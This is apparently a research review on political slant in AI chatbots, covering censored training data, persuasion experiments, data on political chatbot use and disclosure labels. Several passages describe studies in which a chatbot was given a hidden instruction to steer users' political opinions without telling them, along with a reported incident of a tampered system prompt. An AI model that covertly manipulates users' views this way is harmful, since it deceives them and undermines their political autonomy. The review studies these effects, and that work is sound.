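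Both complaints can be right, because someone can know that a model leans left without knowing why it does or whether it moves its users left. Fisher and colleagues' complaint has become outdated faster, because research on users has grown faster than research on causes. Several teams have since tested the effect on users with slanted writing assistants, a chatbot that held an assigned view of feminism, and models as their developers released them.

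### Many audits, few causes

Waight and colleagues don't count the studies of each kind of influence, but their references suggest that the two groups differ less in size than in depth. They cite four earlier papers for the finding that models favour a country more when the question is in its language or the developer is based there. All four mainly compare models' answers, which can reveal a slant but not its cause.

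One of the four is by Urman and Makhortykh, who asked chatbots about the Russian government in Ukrainian, Russian and English. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) reports that Google's chatbot followed known Russian censorship more closely when the question was in Russian. Google's safeguards, the Russian text in its training data, or both could have caused this. The paper also cites several studies that place ChatGPT left of centre, most of which gave it political questionnaires. A researcher can give a model a questionnaire in an afternoon and repeat the test whenever a new model comes out.

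Influence on a model is easier to trace to its cause when someone has announced it. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines how Chinese companies carry out legally required censorship, so the government responsible was known from the start. In the Grok case, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt. Waight and colleagues' complaint is therefore too broad if it covers every kind of influence on models, but it fits influence through training data much better because nobody announces it.

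### Early studies of censored text

Researchers also made this complaint before chatbots were widely used. Yang and Roberts, who both later joined Waight's team, wrote in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) that very little work had studied how governments shape training data. They compared Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since 2015, with Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication, makes editors register under their real names, and accepts only government media as sources on sensitive pages, such as those about national leaders. In 2019 it had about 16 times as many entries as Chinese-language Wikipedia, which made it attractive to developers who needed a lot of text.

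Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so a program can measure whether "democracy" is closer to "stability" or to "chaos". Other researchers had already trained embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. Yang and Roberts took words from ten categories and compared how close they were, in each set of embeddings, to words that Chinese propaganda uses, such as "stability" and "chaos", and then to positive and negative words from a general dictionary.

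The table shows the difference between the encyclopedias as an effect size, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A minus sign means Baidu Baike's embeddings were less favourable than Wikipedia's.

| Category | Propaganda words | General dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
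| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |

Most of the differences are in the direction censorship would produce, and the largest concern the party itself. The exception is dissidents, whom Baidu Baike's embeddings placed closer to the dictionary's positive words than Chinese Wikipedia's did. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike contains too little about these people for the embeddings to form firm associations. Of the 18 dissidents, 12 had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia, even though it is much smaller than Baidu Baike. So when a censor removes almost all mention of someone, a model may learn very little about that person rather than learning negative associations.

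To test whether the differences mattered in use, Yang and Roberts trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines and changing only the embeddings. The two versions were about equally accurate overall but made different mistakes. A headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy was labelled negative with Baidu Baike's embeddings and positive with Wikipedia's. Across headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and collective action, the gap between the versions in the most accurate type of program was a fifth to a half of the gap in the simplest type. More accurate programs may therefore have relied less on the slanted associations, although Waight and colleagues later found no such improvement in larger chatbots.

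Yang and Roberts say they can't isolate the effect of censorship. Censorship influences who becomes an editor, what editors know, and what reviewers delete, so nobody can say what an uncensored Baidu Baike would contain. Chinese Wikipedia is the closest substitute, but its writers are mostly different people.

*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023), by the same two researchers, extends the argument to AI built by companies in democracies and proposes a research agenda. It also points out that data flows the other way. A government that has deleted most criticism from its own internet can use text from abroad to train a program that recognises criticism.

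In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) explains that language matters because more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so a model has few other places to learn Chinese from. He also reports that ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more when asked in Chinese why he was a great leader than when asked in English. That comparison used a single question. Zhou and Zhang tested the effect of language more carefully in a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*, comparing GPT models' answers about the US and China in English and Chinese. Their paper is another of the four that Waight and colleagues cite.

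When researchers compare a model's answers in two languages, translation can change a question's meaning or tone. Ahmed and Knockel (2024), in *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, avoided this problem by asking the same questions in the two scripts used for Chinese. People in mainland China mostly write in Simplified characters, and people in Taiwan and Hong Kong in Traditional ones. The wording can stay the same, but the model receives different characters and may draw on different training text.

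Their paper is mainly a plan, with some exploratory results. They searched Common Crawl for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules and found pages from all but one, the website of Macao's government. Censored text is therefore available to developers, but the search doesn't show how much of it they use. Answers to sample questions in Simplified characters also tended to gloss over China's human rights record.

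Ahmed and colleagues carried out the full study in 2025. They built a classifier that tells censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy, applied it to the answers of popular chatbots, and found signs of censorship in every model. In one example, they asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Its answer in Simplified characters described their farming, music and festivals, and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, while its answer in Traditional characters described surveillance, camps and pressure to give up their religion.

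Using two scripts largely solves the translation problem, but the two groups of writers may still differ for reasons other than censorship, just as Chinese and English writers may. People in Taiwan would probably write more critically about Beijing than people in mainland China even if China censored nothing. To isolate the effect of censorship, a researcher has to control a model's training data, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama.

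### What a persuasion experiment doesn't need to know

In most persuasion experiments, researchers assign the side that the model argues, so nobody has to ask who would choose it in ordinary use. Neither Waight's team nor Fisher's gives this as a reason for the gap, but it is a fairly safe inference from how the experiments work, because researchers can measure a model's effect precisely without knowing anything about developers or governments.

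Such experiments can also be cheap. Fisher and colleagues paid 299 people $15 an hour, which would total less than $4,500 before fees even if everyone took a full hour. They say they preferred hidden text to further training for slanting the model, partly because it required no training data.

Waight and colleagues couldn't run the ideal test of how training data affects a commercial model, because companies don't reveal how they train their models and training many large models on different mixtures of text would cost far too much. The researchers present these as limits on their own work, but it's reasonable to infer that the same obstacles help explain why others have studied influence on models so little.

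But cost can't be the whole explanation. The Llama experiment needed only a few thousand pieces of news to show an effect, so a university team can run a small version of it. Persuasion research can be expensive too, since the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues involved tens of thousands of people. The high price of training explains why nobody outside the companies has run the experiment on a model like GPT-4o, but not why so few people have run it on small open models.

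The test was easier with older technology. In 2021, Yang and Roberts could download embeddings that differed only in the encyclopedia they were trained on, but large language models seldom come in such matched pairs.

### Secret training data

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Twenty of the questions concern training data, such as its largest sources, its mix of languages, and whether any outsider has access to it. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95. Seven companies whose models appear in many studies of slant, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, averaged 36, and xAI scored 14.

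Companies have changed less than the fall from 58 to 40 suggests, because the team rewrote many of the questions and added companies such as xAI that disclose little. But disclosure is clearly low, and Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to raise it on topics such as training data.

Open models help researchers less than one might expect, because developers rarely describe the training data fully. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Meta's Llama models, which Waight and colleagues used for their experiment, have also become harder to study. Stanford University (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Mozilla does describe an exception, a model that a Swiss public consortium released with its data and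 training code. Researchers could search that data for state media and, with enough computing power, retrain the model without that material.

Companies can also withdraw access that researchers already have. Ahmed and Knockel planned to measure how replacing one word in a sentence changed the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the sentence. OpenAI stopped providing those probabilities before they could run the test, so they redesigned it to use only the model's answers.

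New disclosure laws have so far given researchers little they can use. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, and the EU requires a summary too. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the first disclosures as vague. OpenAI's lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, which doesn't show whether a model was trained on state-scripted articles, or on how many. Orr also points out that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to disclose little, so much of the secrecy may have nothing to do with politics. xAI is fighting the California law in court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets.

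Orr argues that even a detailed list of the training data's contents would not make companies accountable, because it wouldn't explain why they chose some data and rejected the rest. Nobody outside the companies knows, for instance, how their web crawlers rank pages for collection. To measure a state's influence, though, researchers need the contents more than the reasons. They would need the text itself, not just a list of websites, because most of the state wording that Waight and colleagues found was outside known government and news sites.

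### Attention and expertise

Waight and colleagues also attribute this gap to the focus of public debate. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, most concern was about China's power to regulate the company. The Grok and Gemini incidents drew attention to what developers do to their own models. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, adds that most scrutiny has focused on what models say rather than the material they learn from.

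This probably explains why people overlooked training data in particular. It is a weaker explanation for the shortage of research on influence on models in general, because a debate about owners and regulators should lead to more studies of them. It did lead to some, such as those by Buyl and colleagues and Guey and colleagues, which compared models by their developers' countries. But such studies still had to infer a developer's actions from its models' answers.

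Another likely reason is that the work requires language skills and local knowledge, though this is inferred from the researchers' methods, not stated by them. Yang and Roberts needed three native Chinese speakers to choose their political words. Waight and colleagues relied on their own earlier work on scripted news. Ahmed and Knockel took their list of 326 websites from an earlier study of Chinese search censorship by the Citizen Lab, their research group at the University of Toronto. A survey experimenter in the US or Britain can start with a list of policy questions in English, but these teams depended on years of earlier research on Chinese censorship that was not about language models.

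This may also explain why most of the evidence is about China. To repeat the Llama experiment for Vietnam or Turkmenistan, someone would first have to identify which newspaper articles the government wrote.

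## How much persuasion happens in ordinary use?

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Hardly anyone uses a chatbot that way at home. In 1959, the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments found much larger effects on attitudes than surveys of the public did. Part of his explanation was that experimenters show the message to everyone in the study, while in daily life people mostly choose what they hear. The same gap appears with chatbots. In an eight-week field experiment, hidden arguments moved opinion about a tenth as far as one open conversation did.

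### The eight-week experiment

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to try a chatbot the team had built. The chatbot could search the web, read files and talk aloud, and it ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. To get participants used to it, the team paid them to use it for four weeks for tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

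The team then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. In the stealth group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. One was a control group of 1,106 people, and the other was a group of 632 who had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

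Under the hidden instruction, the model was to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or poverty, and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. Otherwise it was to leave the subject alone. The Grok prompt of May 2025, by contrast, led Grok to bring up South Africa in chats about baseball. The team chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into many everyday questions.

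The table compares each kind of persuasion with the control condition. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no item (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Users felt it was trying to persuade them (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
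| Users felt it was biased (SD) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The stealth effect is barely statistically significant. The team had predicted its direction in advance and used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one. On the yes-or-no item, the effect could easily be zero, and no effect appeared in any of the seven weekly surveys during the treatment. But the upper end of the interval matters more for judging the danger, and even that is only about a fifth of the overt conversation's effect.

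### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Many people in the stealth group never heard about basic income from the chatbot. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of them. For all three groups, the team then added an economics story to the daily news digest and conversation topics about money to the home page. This raised the share to 60% by the end. Without these additions, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

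A mention didn't always amount to an argument for the assigned side. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who received such an argument by 51 percentage points, which puts the effect on those reached at about 0.07 SD. If these people had moved about as far as those who had the overt conversation, 0.36 SD, the average for the entire stealth group would have been about 0.18 SD, five times the actual average. The roughly tenfold gap between stealth and overt persuasion is therefore the product of two factors: about two from people whom the argument never reached, and about five from its weaker effect on those it did reach.

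The models were more persuasive in a separate test with 1,000 people from the online panel Prolific. A single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, compared with 0.36 SD among the voters in the field experiment. People who regularly take surveys for money may be easier to persuade, though the two sets of conversations may have differed in other ways.

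Secrecy doesn't explain the weak effect either. In the team's side test on social media, the chatbot also hid its purpose, but the team paid people to discuss the subject with it, and their opinions moved by 0.17 SD. A model can therefore persuade people without disclosing that it is trying to, at least when they spend a whole conversation on the topic.

In the stealth conversations, the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People who received at least one argument for the assigned side had two or three such conversations on average, or perhaps 150 words over eight weeks. That isn't much less than 212, so the number of words alone can't explain a fivefold difference. The overt chat probably also contained more argument in sentences that didn't name the policy, and the user could object and get an answer.

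Forgetting probably explains part of the difference too. The team measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while many people in the stealth group had last encountered the argument weeks earlier. Among people who had a natural opening for basic income in a conversation within a day of the final survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the overt effect. Among those with an opening in the final week, it was 0.09 SD. These groups depend on how and when people happened to use the chatbot, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the social media test, where the effect had shrunk to 0.03 SD after nine weeks and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

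Velez and colleagues also tested whether the effect grows with repeated exposure. They replayed each person's conversations from before the treatment to predict how often the chatbot would find an opportunity to persuade them. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted opportunities went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further than the bottom third's. However, the main effect is so small that the test could have missed a doubling of it among the more heavily exposed.

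### Receiving a message and accepting it

The two parts of this explanation match a distinction that the political scientist John Zaller made in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message changes someone's opinion only if the person receives it (encounters it and takes it in) and then accepts it. People who are more likely to receive a message are often less likely to accept it. Those who follow politics closely receive more political messages, but they also have firmer views and more knowledge with which to reject the ones they dislike. People who ignore politics might accept an argument readily, but they seldom hear one.

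Participants in a survey experiment are sure to receive the persuasive message, and the experiment measures whether they accept it. In ordinary use, people may never receive such a message, or may not accept it if they do. The people most likely to bring up politics with a chatbot are probably those who care most about it, and their minds are usually the hardest to change.

Getting people to talk with a chatbot also costs money. *A framework to assess the persuasion risks large language model chatbots pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, 2026) takes this cost into account. A campaign's cost per persuaded voter is the cost of getting one person into a conversation divided by the chance that the conversation changes their mind. If recruiting one voter costs $10 and one conversation in six changes a vote, each changed vote costs $60, even if generating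 the model's text costs almost nothing.

According to Simon, the team estimated that persuasion by a language model costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. That saving of 25% to 52% is far smaller than one would expect from the price of generating text alone. A campaign with a fixed budget might persuade up to about twice as many people. If campaigns compete for attention and drive up its price, some of the saving will disappear.

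### What users noticed

People in the stealth group felt somewhat more strongly than the control group that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.13 to 0.14 points. After correction for the number of questions asked, these results were barely significant, and Velez and colleagues treat them as exploratory.

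The team argues that a company that tried this would risk losing customers. The overt chat supports this, since users noticed its intent about twelve times as strongly. The evidence is weaker for stealth, because people in that group trusted the chatbot as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages. But they were paid for ten conversations a week, so their use was unlikely to drop much even if they were annoyed. Someone who pays for a chatbot, or can quickly switch to another, might leave sooner.

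The consent form had also told participants that they might see persuasive information, which may have made them look for it. Users of a commercial chatbot get no such warning. But journalists and researchers constantly test these chatbots, and a hidden instruction to a model with millions of users has to show up in what the model writes.

### What the experiment could have missed

The study's design probably made the stealth effect larger than it would be in practice. People hold their opinions on basic income less firmly than most, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed ideas like it. Other subjects would also have given the chatbot fewer chances to raise them. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of participants' conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for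 abortion. Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects in a prominent election. *The minimal persuasive effects of campaign contact in general elections*, Kalla and Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments, supports that expectation.

Other features may have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The treatment was only one cautious paragraph in the system prompt. The team did not give the chatbot slanted sources or train the model to persuade, although post-training made a large difference in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Participants had used the chatbot for only about a month, while many people have used ChatGPT for years.

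The arguments against basic income were also weaker than those for it. The model often conceded the policy's benefits before expressing doubts, and it raised the subject less often with people it was meant to turn against the policy. The stealth effect was 0.057 SD for people the model was meant to turn toward basic income and 0.022 SD for those it was meant to turn against it. A company could choose to push users only in the direction its model argues well.

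The experiment also covered only one policy. A company could instead tilt its model slightly to the left or right on every issue, which would make nearly any political conversation a chance to persuade. Outsiders would then have many more answers in which to detect the tilt. No one knows whether small shifts on many issues would add up to a change in how people vote. The experiment also doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because the team cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, when the initial effect turned out to be so small.

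### How often people discuss politics with a chatbot

A chatbot has the best chance to persuade when the user raises politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a broad category that includes academic research and help with government services. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in just 0.01%, or about 25 conversations.

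A narrower definition gives a much lower figure for politics as a whole. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026, and finds that politics and public records make up about half a percent of US conversations, ranking 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of these conversations ended in an explanation, and only 3% in advice or a recommendation. The most common requests across all topics concerned work and school, so Claude's users may discuss politics less than people who use other chatbots.

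People talk to models about politics more around elections. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary increased the share of political conversations by about 20%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on the day of the midterms, about 10% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share for elections. A yearly average would therefore understate a company's opportunity to influence a vote, because the conversations are concentrated in the days when an effect has the least time to fade.

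It is harder to say how much political use has grown since the previous election. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* put election-related activity at under 0.5% of use for most of that year and just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential vote. Those figures cover all the company's products, including the interface other businesses build on, so they aren't directly comparable with the later ones. The share in late September 2026 was not obviously higher, but each percentage point represented more people, since Anthropic says more people used Claude during these midterms than during any previous US election.

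Surveys count people instead of conversations, and their numbers look much larger. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 US adults in late September, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% said they had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for.

The figures of 10% of adults and 0.01% of conversations seem hard to reconcile. Someone who has ten conversations a week and asks for voting advice once a year adds very little to the second figure. But at ten conversations per user, 0.01% still means that only one user in a thousand asked for such advice that week, and at that rate it would take about two years to reach one in ten. Part of the difference must come from people who told pollsters they planned to ask but waited until the last few days or never did. People may also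 think of asking for a candidate's record as getting help in deciding, while Anthropic counts it as a request for information.

Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to weigh their options, or to choose for them, in judicial races and ballot measures than in prominent contests. Voters know least about these contests, so the usual link between political interest and resistance to persuasion may not hold. A person who follows national politics closely can still have no opinion about two candidates for county judge, and someone who asks about them has good reason to read the answer. If a model has much influence over votes today, these contests are a likely place to find it, and a field experiment on basic income would not have detected it.

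### Campaigns that text voters with AI

Campaigns can't wait for voters to ask about a candidate, so some used language models to text voters first. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how this worked in the midterms. The campaign gives a model approved material about the candidate and instructions on how to talk to voters. The model then holds text conversations, thousands in a day if necessary, and records what each person cares about. In some campaigns, it also tries to change people's minds.

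One of the candidates was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a heavily Republican district in West Virginia. Parsi told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people didn't want. He used the texts anyway because he thought they would help voters feel that the campaign was listening. A candidate with few volunteers may use a model mainly to have conversations with voters at all, regardless of how persuasive it is.

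In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), the head of Akillion, which lets customers run their own bots, describes the product as a trained AI employee that can answer questions on subjects such as police reform and taxes. Campaigns then use what voters tell the bots to shape later messages. Others in the political texting business told NPR that texts are a limited and annoying tool and that AI won't improve them.

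The one response rate on record gives their view some support. Citing CBS, Tadepalli reports that 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the exchange for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 longer exchanges. If everyone who replied moved 21 percentage points, as people did in the overt conversation about basic income, the campaign would gain about 360 votes. If only the longer exchanges had that effect, it would gain 36 to 71.

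Both estimates are generous, because voters hold firmer views on candidates than on basic income, and some people who reply to a campaign's text already support it or are writing to complain. Still, a few hundred votes can decide a local race, and sending more texts is cheap. The response rate measures how many people received the message. To learn whether anyone accepted it, a campaign would have to text a randomly chosen half of its list and later survey both halves.

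### The sceptical case and the replies to it

Simon argues that persuading someone is easy compared with getting their attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit what models can do, for good or bad purposes, for the foreseeable future. The eight-week experiment, which came out almost three months after his essay, supports both points.

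Tadepalli goes further and says that persuasion in studies does not translate to the real world. He points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and that Republicans lost badly. He argues that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

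This is weak evidence about language models, because the large effects in experiments come from conversations rather than ads. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the AI-generated ads. Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, and an error of that size could easily hide a one-point shift in either direction. Election results can rule out an enormous effect of the kind some people feared, but they are little help in detecting a small one.

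His evidence on covert foreign campaigns is better, because the operators had every reason to use whatever worked. In OpenAI's first report on such campaigns, from 2024, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, since no one else was answering. But these campaigns failed to reach readers, so they don't show what would have happened if people had read the posts. The models were also much weaker than today's.

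Tadepalli also suspects that people who sign up for experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That may be true of some panels, but it can't explain the gap between the stealth and overt groups in the eight-week experiment, because Velez and colleagues drew both groups at random from the same voters and varied the conversation.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion to the sceptics but with less confidence, writing that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Linch thinks that people understand models' persuasive ability much less well than their ability in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch also counts relationship-building and mass persuasion as parts of persuasive ability, and having a chatbot mention a policy in passing for eight weeks doesn't test either one.

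One reply to the sceptics is that small effects can decide close elections, as Velez and colleagues themselves concede. If half of all voters used a chatbot that favoured one candidate, and it made one in a hundred of those users switch to that candidate, the margin would change by one percentage point, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Some elections are closer than that. But the one-in-a-hundred figure is the estimate for an easy issue, with paid users and extra prompts to talk about money, and the interval around it includes zero. A similar instruction would probably have a smaller effect in a national race.

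Another reply is that use is growing. If people start consulting a chatbot before every vote, the bottleneck Simon describes will matter less, because voters will already be paying attention. Judging by the September figures, this hasn't happened yet, but the jump on Election Day suggests that it could. More use would let a slanted model reach more people, but it wouldn't make a passing remark more convincing, and the weakness of such remarks was the larger part of the gap.

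The strongest reason for caution is that the experiment tested only one, fairly gentle, method. A developer could train a model to find and use better openings. Slanted sources could also matter more than a hidden instruction, because they affect the whole answer to a question the user asked, rather than two sentences at the end of an answer about something else. Sources can be slanted without anyone intending it. Velez says in The Philadelphia Inquirer that chatbots are becoming more accurate but probably favour candidates who are vocal in the local press and on social media, since their positions are easier to find. A voter in Corona, California, told the paper that he had turned to Claude because the election for governor had 61 candidates, so he would have had trouble noticing which ones the answer left out.

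## Does knowing about a model's slant protect the user?

A warning could help people who wouldn't notice a slant on their own. In experiments, its effect has depended largely on its content. Telling people they are talking with an AI has made little difference in most tests, while telling them the AI may be trying to persuade them has cut the AI's persuasive effect roughly in half. But giving the second warning honestly requires knowing what the model is doing.

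### Labels that say "AI"

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Labeling chatbots as AI doesn't seem to make people harder to persuade, though it may be worth doing for other reasons.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. On average, the messages moved readers 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0. Most readers believed the labels,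 but the word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI.

People can rate a source lower and still be swayed by its arguments. This limits what we can conclude from earlier studies, which often seemed to show that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes several in which people rated AI-labelled texts as less persuasive or their source as less competent.

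In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a plain AI label. A chatbot running on GPT-5.6 argued for one of 60 policies with 1,500 UK adults, who knew the chatbot represented a campaign. It moved people 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one based on the EU's design. In every group, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot, so the label added almost nothing to what they knew.

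Telling people that they are talking with an AI may not make it less persuasive, even if they would otherwise take it for a person. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. They told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups. In the expert group, 45% later wrote about their partner as a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

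*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) did find a difference among 554 people from the US and the UK who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7 points among participants who knew they were debating an AI, but by 13 among those who thought they were debating a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. It hardly changed in a control group. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral.

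Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health questions, and that distrust of chatbots has grown since the earlier study. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because the team excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those meant to believe it. Including them would shrink the gap from 6 points to 4 if their beliefs changed only as much as the AI group's, and to under 2 if their beliefs didn't change at all.

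Labels have clearer effects on pictures and headlines than on arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images in social media posts reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 SD. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* finds that readers doubt headlines with this label even when the headlines are true or a person wrote them. A photo of a flood is no longer evidence once someone learns that a model made it, and a headline offers little to judge besides its source. Labels probably affect arguments less because readers can assess an argument, such as one about rent control, without knowing who wrote it.

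### Origin and political slant

Knowing who built a model might give people a better reason to doubt it. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced GPT-4o to 403 Americans as either DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Over three rounds, the chatbot argued against each participant's view on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

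Before the conversation, people trusted the supposedly Chinese model's honesty and good intentions less, by 0.26 SD, but rated it no less competent. Opinions then moved by about 10 points on average, with no detectable difference between the two names. Afterwards, people rated the two about equally objective.

This evidence is limited because the test rules out only differences of 0.28 SD or more, about 5 points, which is half the whole shift. The Chinese name could have reduced persuasion by a quarter without the study detecting it. Also, neither topic was a dispute between the two countries, such as Taiwan, where people would have more reason to expect a slant.

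In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told people directly about a model's slant. Each of their 2,144 American participants held one of six economic views that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, instructed to be persuasive but truthful, argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

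Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their own party's views. Another read a similar warning and facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photo of him beside a politician from the other party. A third group read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The control group read nothing.

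On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 with the shorter party warning and 0.86 with the longer one. Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general notice did. Among people who had held the view strongly, 34% of the control group reversed it completely, compared with 22% of those who read the longer warning.

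Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left, Democrats read that it leaned right, and the warnings made both groups harder to persuade. So the protection came from believing the model was slanted, whether or not it was. In this case, the warnings made people less likely to accept a view that most economists share. A politician could weaken an accurate chatbot's influence in the same way by calling it biased.

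### Intent

Telling people that a model might be trying to persuade them reduced its effect the most. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a third group saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its aim. Their opinions moved 6.3 points, about half as far as in the other two groups. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. The group saw all of this at once, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most.

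Few campaigns would volunteer such a disclosure, and those that did could misstate their purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that the disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

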